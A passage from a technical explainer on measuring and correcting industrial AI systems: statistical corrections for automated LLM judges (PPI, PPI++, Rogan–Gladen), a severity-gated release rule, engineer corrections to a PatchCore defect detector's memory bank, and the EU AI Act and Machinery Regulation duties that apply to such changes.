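| 24 | 20 / 4 | 4.8 points | about 250 |
| 12 | 10 / 2 | 3.5 points | about 460 |
| 4 | 3 / 1 | 2.3 points | about 1,110 |

Halving the disagreements raises the judge's value from 50 extra reviews to 260. The team would do better to ignore the worst judge in the table.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this weakness by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

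estimate = E(reviewed) + λ × [A(all) − A(reviewed)]

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 gives the experts' average alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the best weight λ for pass-or-fail scores. It is essentially the share of the judge's passes that experts also pass, minus the share of the judge's fails that experts pass. Here that is 160/180 − 4/20 ≈ 0.69. The estimate becomes 82.7% with a margin of 4.5 points, a gain in precision equivalent to about 75 extra reviews instead of 50. For the worst judge in the table, the weight falls to 0.21 and the result is about as precise as the experts' verdicts alone.

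Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They used 10% of the votes as the reviewed sample and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. For three of the six combinations of judge and chatbots, the uncorrected judge's 90% interval never contained the true result in 1,000 random splits of the data. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, and were 27 to 30 points wide on average. The usual formula would give a narrower interval, about 24 to 26 points, from the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample alone, so these judges seem to have been too weak to add anything.

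The weight comes from the reviewed answers, so it is unreliable when there are very few. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for such calculations, cites a finding that in small samples PPI can do worse than the experts' scores alone. The package reports no judge-based statistics for fewer than 15 labelled items. A decision about a release needs far more than 15, which is only the minimum for the calculation.

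### Working back from the judge's error rates

An older correction uses the reviewed answers only to measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges.

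In the example, the judge passes 160 of the 164 good answers, or 97.6%, and wrongly passes 20 of the 36 bad ones, or 55.6%. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's passes consist of good answers it passed correctly and bad answers it passed by mistake:

0.91 = 0.976 × θ + 0.556 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives (0.91 − 0.556) / (0.976 − 0.556) ≈ 0.844. In general terms, *sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails:

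θ = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is thus 84.4%, compared with 83.0% from PPI. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that both methods fit the formula with λ. They differ only in the weight, which for Rogan–Gladen is 1 divided by the denominator above, or 1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.38:

| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
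|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0 | 82.0% | 5.3 points |
| PPI++ | 0.69 | 82.7% | 4.5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 83.0% | 4.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.38 | 84.4% | 8.0 points |

The methods disagree only because the judge passed 91% of all the answers but 90% of the reviewed ones, so the sample may have been slightly worse than the whole batch. Rogan–Gladen treats this one-point gap as a real difference in quality. This judge's pass rate rises by only 0.42 points for every extra percentage point of good answers, so the method estimates that the whole batch has 2.38 percentage points more good answers than the sample. PPI++ allows for the likelihood that much of the gap is due to chance.

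If the expert sample is drawn at random from the batch being evaluated, PPI++ is a better choice than Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples Rogan–Gladen is never more precise than ordinary PPI, and equals it only if the judge is perfect. In the example, Rogan–Gladen is even less precise than using the experts alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 was almost worth using. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

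Rogan–Gladen is useful when the reviewed answers come from another batch with a different share of good answers. Suppose the judge passes only 80% of the next month's answers and no expert has time to review any. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct share of good answers, (0.80 − 0.556) / 0.42, or about 58%. Subtracting last month's eight points would give 72%, which is too high because the judge wrongly passes more than half of the bad answers and this batch has more of them. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, in which only the share of good answers changed between batches, Rogan–Gladen stayed accurate and PPI did not.

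The method measures the two error rates separately, so a team can also choose more bad answers for review than a random sample would contain. This helps when bad answers are rare, as long as the chosen ones are no easier to spot than the bad answers in normal use.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a favourable case, in which an automated judge sorted 65,704 pairs of items from different peer reviews into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the judge missed 13% of the similar pairs and wrongly matched 3% of the others. The weight for such a judge is about 1.2, so small errors in the pass rate hardly grow. With a poor judge, the estimate can be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), which covers medical tests, notes that this happens if the test finds fewer cases than its false positives alone should produce.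 For the maintenance judge, it would happen if the judge's pass rate were below 55.6%.

### Predicting the expert's score for each answer

PPI and Rogan–Gladen correct an average but don't show which of the 3,640 passed answers are bad. *Post-hoc calibration* tries to correct individual scores without changing the judge. It fits a small statistical model that predicts the expert's score from the judge's output.

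Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, use the judge's written rationale as well as its score. Software converts the rationale into a long list of numbers that represent its meaning. A regression then learns from past expert scores how much weight to give each number and the judge's own score. In a constructed example with one feature instead of thousands, it might learn this rule for scores from 1 to 5:

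predicted expert score = 0.5 + 0.7 × judge's score − 1.5 if the rationale mentions a missing safety step

A judge might write "correct diagnosis, though it does not mention isolating the motor" and still give the answer a 4. The rule then gives a prediction of 0.5 + 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.8. Without the remark about isolation, the prediction would be 3.3. The judge's comment identifies the omission, but its score gives the omission less weight than the experts would.

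Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7. With 859 human ratings to learn from, it cut the average error of a judge called Prometheus from 2.04 points to 1.36. Even with 86 ratings, the squared error was lower than the original judge's. But the correlation between Prometheus's scores and the human ratings barely improved, rising from 0.317 to 0.323, and for a judge based on Llama it fell from 0.277 to 0.225. At a correlation of 0.32, even perfectly scaled predictions have a squared error only about 10% lower than that of predicting the average human rating for every summary. Most of the reduction in error must therefore have come from moving the scores to the right part of the scale.

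A plant can get that part of the benefit more cheaply with the method in *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), which matches the judge's scores to the experts' by rank. If the judge gives a 5 to the top 30% of answers and the experts give one only to the top 10%, only the top third of the judge's 5s stay 5s. This makes the scores as strict overall as the experts', but it can't change the judge's ranking of the answers. *SAJA* falls between the two methods. It has the judge score several criteria in one call, then learns how to combine the scores.

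Calibrated scores can also replace the raw scores in PPI, which shrinks the margin if they agree better with the experts. The 200 reviews used to measure the errors must then be held out from calibration, or the margin will look too small. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) also keeps its calibration and test data separate.

### Choosing which answers to review

The estimated pass rate will be too high if a plant tries to save time by sending its experts only the answers that the judge failed. In the 200-answer sample, the experts passed four of the 20 answers that the judge had failed, so the average difference on those 20 answers is +20 points. Adding that to the judge's 91% gives an impossible pass rate of 111%.

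Reviewing only the answers that the judge failed can't show how many bad answers it passed. If the sample is typical, about 290 of the 360 answers it failed are bad, but about 400 of the 3,640 it passed are bad too.

A team may still have good reason to review some kinds of answer more than others. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 answers concern dangerous work, such as opening pressurised pipes. A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 of them. The team instead picks 100 answers at random from the dangerous group and 100 from the other 3,600:

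| Group | Answers | Reviewed | Experts pass | Judge passes | Each review represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | 400 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 4 answers |
| Other work | 3,600 | 100 | 85 | 92 | 36 answers |

The experts passed 145 of the 200, or 72.5%, but dangerous work makes up half of this sample and only a tenth of the batch. The remedy is to count each review as many times as the number of answers it represents:

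(60 × 4 + 85 × 36) / 4,000 = 82.5%

The same weights work for PPI. The experts passed 20 fewer answers than the judge in the first group and 7 fewer in the second, so the correction is (−20 × 4 − 7 × 36) / 4,000 = −8.3 points. The estimate is 91 − 8.3 = 82.7%. Without the weights, the correction would have been −13.5 points.

Chen and colleagues give the general form, in which each review counts in proportion to 1 divided by the chance that its answer was selected for review. The team therefore has to record that chance for each answer. Every answer also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for a group of answers that nobody reviewed.

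Oversampling dangerous work widens the margin of error on the experts' overall pass rate from 5.3 points to 6.4, because 100 reviews have to represent 3,600 answers. But it narrows the margin for dangerous work from about 21 points to 10. This is usually worthwhile for a plant, since detecting a 60% pass rate on dangerous work matters more than a point of precision in the overall average.

### When the experts or the assistant change

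Both corrections treat the experts' verdicts as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that experts either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes. Suppose instead that two engineers review 100 answers each, and one passes 88% while the other passes 76%. Some of the gap may be chance, but if one engineer is stricter, the estimate depends on who did the reviewing. The stricter engineer alone would have produced an estimate about six points lower, and the 4.8-point margin doesn't allow for this.

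Occasional slips by the expert also bias the pass rate. If 83% of answers are good and the expert misjudges 5% of all answers at random, the expert will pass 0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.05, or about 80%. The rate falls because there are more good answers to fail by mistake than bad ones to pass. This error stays the same however many answers the expert reads, so the two engineers' time is better spent reviewing some of the same answers and settling their disagreements, as the EngTrace experts did. If a gap remains, the team should report it next to the margin.

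The team can reuse the 200 reviews if it changes the judge, but not if it changes the assistant, because the new assistant may make mistakes that are harder for the judge to detect.

Fiedler shows that reusing old error rates can badly distort a comparison. He compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one automated judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge distinguished right from wrong answers moderately well for Qwen but barely for Gemma. With separate reviews for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

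A new product can have the same effect as a new model. If the plant installs pumps that the judge has little information about, the judge may accept wrong answers of a kind it would have rejected for the old pumps.

Even with new reviews, small improvements are hard to detect. If the plant reviews 200 answers from each of two versions, and each estimate has a margin of 4.8 points, the margin for the difference is about 4.8 × √2, or 6.7 points. Asking both versions the same questions can reduce this margin. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an example from chatbot research in which automated scores put one condition 11.3 points above another. Correcting each condition for its own error rates reduced the gap to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so either condition could actually be higher.

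### Findings that should not be averaged

If one of the 200 reviewed answers tells a technician to open a valve on a pipe that is still under pressure, counting it as a fail lowers the experts' pass rate by only half a percentage point. One more tidy shift report would offset that in the average, but it wouldn't make the instruction any less dangerous to a technician who follows it.

One such answer is also unlikely to be the only one. If the sample of 200 is typical of the batch, about 20 of the 4,000 answers are dangerous, although the number could plausibly be anywhere from one to 110. Finding no dangerous answers in the sample wouldn't prove that the assistant is safe either, because the 95% upper limit would still be about 1.5%, or 60 answers in the batch. To find dangerous answers, experts should search where such answers are most likely, including among those the judge flagged. Reviewing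 only flagged answers is a problem when estimating an average, which this search doesn't require.

An automated judge can help search for defects, but its reporting none is weak evidence that there are none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions, in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula could not correct for the missed defects, because it gives zero or less whenever the judge reports none, whatever the true number.

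### A release rule with a severity gate

A plant can therefore separate the two decisions. A *severity gate* blocks a release because of a single dangerous finding, and a threshold for average quality applies only once the gate is clear:

1. Before the review, engineers write a list of severe faults, such as telling a technician to bypass a guard or work on a live circuit.
2. If any reviewer reports a severe fault, the release stops, whatever the average.
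3. A second engineer who knows the equipment checks the report within a working day. If the second engineer confirms it, the release stays blocked until the team has fixed the cause and experts have reviewed new answers to similar questions. If the two engineers disagree, the plant's safety officer decides and records the reason.
4. If no severe report is open, the team releases the assistant provided that the lower end of the 95% interval for its pass rate is at least 75%.

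In the example, the lower end is 83 − 4.8 = 78.2%, so the assistant meets the illustrative quality threshold of 75%. The answer about the pressurised pipe would still block it, even if its average were 99%. If the plant required 80%, the assistant would fail, although its estimated pass rate is 83%. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 530 reviews. The team should decide on the number of reviews in advance, because it is more likely to pass an assistant by luck if it adds a few reviews at a time and stops as soon as the result is good enough.

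A gate lets one reviewer block a release, even if that reviewer is mistaken, overcautious or dislikes the project. The risk of blocking a safe release grows with the number of reviews. If reviewers wrongly report one safe answer in 500 as dangerous, then 200 reviews will stop a completely safe release 33% of the time (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). Staff at a plant where this happens often will start to ignore the gate.

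The second engineer's check answers much of this objection. If that engineer wrongly confirms one false report in ten, a safe release stays blocked only about 4% of the time, not counting disputes that the safety officer decides wrongly. The first reviewer can then delay a release by a day but can't stop it alone. Reviewers who are unsure can also speak up more easily, because they only have to ask for a check. The second engineer shouldn't be able to dismiss a report alone either, since the first reviewer may have noticed something the second missed, so disagreements go to the safety officer.

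Blocking a release can also be dangerous. If technicians already use an older version of the assistant, they will keep using it while the new one is blocked, and the older one may give worse advice. So when the engineers confirm a severe fault, they should ask the version in use the same question. If it gives the same faulty instruction, the plant must immediately stop it from answering such questions.

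## Letting quality engineers correct a defect detector

A release rule can keep a faulty AI system out of use, but it doesn't fix the fault. Fixing a defect detector usually means retraining it, which requires new labelled images and a machine-learning engineer. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) estimates that this can take weeks to months in regulated factories. It proposes instead that the quality engineer who already checks the detector's alarms correct it directly.

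### How PatchCore scores a part

The method works on PatchCore, one of the 19 detectors that Los Alamos tried. PatchCore keeps a *memory bank*, a collection of numerical descriptions of small patches of normal parts. In the version that Abbas and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. An image network, trained earlier on everyday photographs, divides each photograph into a grid of 28 × 28 patches. It describes each of the 784 patches with 1,536 numbers, and patches that look alike get similar numbers.
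2. The software collects the patches from all the normal training images and keeps 1% of them, spread out to cover the full range of normal appearance.
3. For each patch of a new photograph, the software finds the nine most similar entries in the bank and averages the distances to them.
4. The largest of these 784 averages is the photograph's score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software flags the part.

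The scoring rule is therefore:

score = the largest value, over all patches p, of the average distance from p to its 9 nearest bank entries

The software flags a part if even one patch is strange. In a constructed example, each patch has a single brightness value, and the software averages over three entries instead of nine. The bank holds 10, 11, 12, 20, 21 and 22, and the threshold is 5. A supplier starts delivering parts with a paler coating, whose patches measure 29, 30 and 31. The patch at 31 is 9, 10 and 11 away from its three nearest entries, so the part scores 10 and the software flags it, although it has no defect.

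### What a correction does

If the engineer judges the flagged part to be normal, the software adds its patches to the bank. The image network stays the same, so there is nothing to retrain, and the correction works from the next photograph onwards. In the example, the bank gains 29, 30 and 31:

| Patch on a later part | Score before the correction | Score after | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
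| 32, the same pale coating | 11 | 2 | Passed |
| 60, a scratch down to bare metal | 39 | 30 | Flagged |

Most patches of a flagged part usually look like ones already in the bank. A *novelty gate* leaves these out:

add patch p only if the distance from p to its nearest bank entry is greater than the limit

The limit is the median of this distance for the normal patches in the images under review, measured before any correction. In the tests, the gate let in an average of 271 of the 784 patches for each corrected metal nut. For tiles, where the bank already covered normal appearance well, it let in only 65.

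The engineer can also report a defect that the detector missed. The software then deletes the five bank entries nearest to the part's most unusual patch, so similar patches should score higher in future.

### Results on 15 kinds of product

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, from screws to carpet. For each category, they randomly assigned 70% of the test photographs to review and held out the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. Instead of an engineer, software looked up the correct label of each reviewed photograph and applied the matching correction, up to 30 times in each run.

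They measured the results by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the eight categories whose held-out scores changed significantly without the gate:

| Category | AUROC before | Change without the gate | Change with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | +0.146 | +0.101 |
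| Metal nut | 0.900 | +0.098 | +0.089 |
| Zipper | 0.877 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
| Screw | 0.870 | +0.040 | +0.048 |
| Tile | 0.981 | −0.013 | −0.001 |
| Pill | 0.928 | −0.023 | +0.007 |
| Transistor | 0.962 | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| Grid | 0.866 | −0.047 | −0.031 |

Corrections significantly harmed four categories without the gate, but only grid with it. Grid's corrections added plenty of new patches, so its errors don't seem to come from gaps in the bank, and the cause is still unknown.

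The toothbrush figures are less reliable than they appear. There are only 42 test photographs, so each held-out set contains about four normal toothbrushes and nine defective ones. That gives about 36 pairs of one normal and one defective toothbrush, and ranking one pair the other way changes the AUROC by about 0.028. The 20 divisions also reuse the same 42 photographs, so they are not independent, and the significance tests overstate the certainty of the results.

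The method helped most when the detector had few normal photographs to learn from. A new production line may have only a handful of parts confirmed to be good, so the researchers also built banks from ten normal photographs and allowed up to 90 corrections. Corrections significantly improved detection in 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed it in none. In the 11 categories where the ten-photograph detector was meaningfully worse than the fully trained one, corrections closed a median 66% of the gap. For metal nuts and toothbrushes, the corrected detector even scored higher than the fully trained one, though the fully trained one would have scored higher still if it had also been corrected. For screws, the score started at 0.467, no better than guessing, and reached only 0.671 after 90 reviews.

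Part of this gain may be possible without an engineer, by keeping more patches from the ten photographs. They contain 7,840 patches, but the starting bank kept 1% of them, or 78. One correction without the gate can add ten times that number. The bank could hold 12,000 entries, enough for all the patches from the ten photographs. Abbas and colleagues did not test a detector that kept them all, and a plant should try this before it asks engineers for corrections.

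### Which reviews were worth the time

Reporting missed defects had almost no benefit. When the simulated engineer corrected only false alarms on toothbrushes, the final scores on all 20 divisions were the same as when both false alarms and missed defects were corrected. When only missed defects were corrected, the average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.826 to 0.814.

A missed defect scores low because it resembles something normal, so the bank entries nearest to it usually describe sound parts. Deleting them makes sound parts look abnormal too. The deletions did little harm mainly because they tended to remove the wrong entries. When a smaller trial targeted the patch that had determined the score, the AUROC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55. Adding a second bank of known defects did not work either. The AUROC for screws fell by 0.299 and was lower than with the standard method on all 20 divisions.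 An engineer who finds a missed crack therefore needs another way to use that knowledge.

The order of the reviews hardly mattered. Teams often start by showing experts the cases a model is least certain about, which here were the photographs that scored closest to the threshold. This did no better than random order on any category. The reviews usually continued until few errors remained, and by then the order can make little difference. On metal nuts, the uncertain-first order reached its best score after four reviews, compared with nine for random order. A plant with thousands of photographs and time for only a few reviews might therefore still benefit from reviewing uncertain cases first, but the study didn't test this.

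Abbas and colleagues estimate that a review session for toothbrushes or metal nuts takes 13 to 20 minutes. The estimate assumes that the engineer sees only photographs the detector got wrong, which the simulation could pick out because it had the correct labels. A real engineer would have to look through correct alarms to find the false ones, and through passed parts to find the missed defects. Since the missed defects contributed nothing, a plant can limit the review to alarms, which its engineers probably check anyway.

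### Why reviewed examples cannot test the correction

The reviewed toothbrush photographs reached an AUROC of 1.000 on every division, while the held-out photographs averaged 0.972. After a correction, the bank contains copies of the reviewed part's own patches, so that part's anomaly score is close to zero whether or not the detector has improved on others. In the categories that the ungated corrections harmed, the AUROC for reviewed photographs still rose, so an engineer watching only that figure would have kept making the detector worse.

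Reviewed photographs can also distort the threshold. The software sets it so that about 90% of the normal photographs under review score below it, and recalculates it after each correction. Corrected photographs score very low, so the threshold drops and the next-highest-scoring normal photograph becomes a false alarm. This probably explains why the simulated engineer corrected an average of 7.6 of the roughly eight normal toothbrushes in each review set. A plant should set the threshold using normal parts that nobody has used for corrections.

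The same rule applies to rubrics and automated judges tuned on experts' comments. Suppose a team tunes a judge on 60 of its 100 graded answers. The judge then agrees with the engineer on 57 of those 60 and on 30 of the other 40. It agrees on 87% of all 100 answers, but the team should expect about 75% agreement on new ones.

Near-copies cause the same problem. A second photograph of a reviewed part, another recording from the same bearing or a reworded question belongs in the same group as the original. A held-out set also becomes less reliable if the team keeps testing new versions on it and choosing the best. Megahed and Chen (2026) avoided this in *Beyond CLIP*, a study of inspection prompts. They improved the prompts' wording using one set of photographs, calibrated the model's probabilities on a second set for four of the five products, and tested each setup once on a third. Software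 confirmed that the wording had not changed before the test.

### What one wrong verdict could do

The simulated engineer was always right. Real inspectors miss flaws, as attribute agreement studies show, and if an engineer calls a defective part normal, its patches go into the bank. Without the gate, all 784 do:

| Memory bank | Entries before | Share from the defective part afterwards |
|---|---|---|
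| Built from ten normal photographs | 78 | 91% |
| Fully trained, toothbrush | 470 | 63% |
| At its upper limit | 12,000 | 6% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest for small banks, where the method also helps most. But a large bank gives less protection than you might expect from the 6%. The score depends only on the nine nearest entries, so nine close matches for a crack may hide similar cracks, however large the bank is. In the brightness example, if the engineer passes a scratched part with patches at 59, 60 and 61, a later scratch at 62 would score 2 instead of 32.

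The gate doesn't help here. It rejects the familiar patches and admits the unfamiliar ones, which on a defective part include the defect.

The simulated engineer also never saw correct alarms, when this mistake is most likely, but a real engineer would see many. An engineer who recognises 95% of defects and reviews 20 defective parts has a 64% chance of adding at least one to the bank (1 − 0.95²⁰). The software should therefore have an "unsure" button that leaves the bank unchanged, and when the bank is small, it should add a part only after two engineers have separately called it normal.

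### Other ways to use the feedback

Adding patches suits only detectors with a memory bank, and only false alarms. A team can use an engineer's verdicts in several other ways:

| Change | What it can fix | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Too many false alarms, or too many missed defects | Fewer of one means more of the other |
| Retrain the model | New types of defect | The model may get worse at what it did before |
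| Rewrite the prompt | Criteria that are vague or wrong | New wording may change verdicts on unrelated parts |
| Add a regression test | Known errors that return unnoticed | Passing says little about new kinds of error |

Moving the threshold is the simplest change, but it doesn't distinguish a pale coating from a faint scratch. In the brightness example, a threshold of 12 would accept the coating, but also every defect that scores between 5 and 12. Adding patches lowers the score only for parts that resemble the corrected one.

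Retraining can teach a model to name new defects if there are enough examples. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira et al., 2026) describes a system for checking the print on Philips electric shavers. The researchers had only 10 to 15 real training photographs of each defect, so they used an image generator to make more. Their better classifier named 16 of 24 test photographs correctly when trained on 50 images per defect, and 20 when trained on 500. With so few test photographs, the true accuracy of the 500-image version could be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. The design sends uncertain cases to a person and uses unfamiliar defects for further retraining, but the researchers have not yet tested either step on a production line.

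Some newer inspection models need no retraining because they work from a written description of a good part and a defective one. Megahed and Chen used an AI agent to improve these descriptions by studying the models' mistakes. For 3D printing, the first description of a defective part mentioned only a "visible manufacturing defect or anomaly". The agent's final version described broken strands, gaps and bulging plastic. The AUROC of one model, Jev, rose from 0.59 to 0.78 on the photographs the agent had studied. With the new description, it was 0.83 on test photographs the agent had not studied, though Jev still missed 40% of the defective prints. An experienced inspector could probably have written a good description from the start, as Megahed and Chen suggest, but no inspector took part in their study.

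A *regression test* is a stored case that every new version must get right. It doesn't change the model, but it is a good use for the missed defects that a memory bank can't learn from. The engineer saves the photograph of the missed crack, and the team tests each later version on it.

### Keeping track of the changes

When corrections take effect at once, the detector that inspects parts in the afternoon is no longer the one somebody tested in the morning. A plant can avoid this by applying the engineer's verdict to the part immediately but adding the correction to a copy of the bank. At the end of the shift, software tests the copy on held-out parts, and someone decides whether to use it.

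Each new version needs a record, as in this constructed example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Bank 14, made from bank 13; same image network |
| Reason | Eight false alarms on the new supplier's paler coating |
| Reviewers | Engineers A and B, who judged the eight parts separately |
| Change | 1,930 patches added, each stored with the name of its photograph |
| Held-out test, 400 normal parts | False alarms fell from 38 to 22 |
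| Held-out test, 64 defective parts | Both versions flagged the same 60 |
| Approval | The quality manager, who had reviewed none of the eight parts |
| Rollback | Restore bank 13 and recheck every part that bank 14 passed |

The held-out set needs enough defective parts to reveal whether a correction has done harm. If a correction makes the detector miss 5% of the defects it used to catch, a test with 59 of those defects has a 95% chance of including at least one that it now misses. With nine, as in the toothbrush test, the chance is 37%. The set also needs recent parts. If all its photographs are older than the paler coating, the test can detect harm from the correction but not its benefit.

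A rollback requires a full copy of the previous bank. Deleting the patches added by a bad correction doesn't restore the good entries that the software discards at random whenever the bank exceeds its limit. A copy of a 12,000-entry bank takes up only about 74 megabytes. Restoring the old bank doesn't recover the defective parts that the bad version let through. To find them, the plant has to store the detector version with every inspection, which is one of the fields missing from the Los Alamos exports.

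### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Three of them concern corrections like these:

- *Human oversight* (Article 14). The provider must design the system so that people can monitor it, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.
- *Monitoring after sale* (Article 72). The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan.
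- *Substantial modification* (Articles 3 and 43). A change counts as substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The date is 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in gas, water and electricity supply. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. A system already on the market when the duties begin generally comes under them only after a significant change to its design.

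The amendment also means that an AI system used solely for quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Many defect detectors will therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

The amendment took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and obliges the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must cover human oversight and monitoring, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

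The likely position of three detectors is as follows:

| Detector | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Finds cosmetic scratches on shavers | Not a safety component, so the high-risk duties don't apply |
| Finds cracks in brake discs before delivery | The exemption for quality control doesn't cover it, but it may still not be high-risk because it is not part of the brake; the company needs legal advice |
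| Stops a robot when a person comes close | A safety function in a machine, so the Machinery Regulation applies |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. The definition covers a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make new protective measures necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety controls. Under both laws, a company that substantially modifies a product it bought takes over the manufacturer's or provider's duties.

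A European Parliament summary of the Machinery Regulation lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" among the products that an outside body must assess. It isn't clear whether this includes the robot's camera if its memory bank changes only when an engineer approves a correction.

A supplier that wants its customers' engineers to make corrections should therefore describe the procedure in its original assessment, including who may add images, how much the bank may grow and which held-out test each version must pass. Corrections within those limits are much easier to defend as planned changes. Replacing the image network would probably still need a new assessment.
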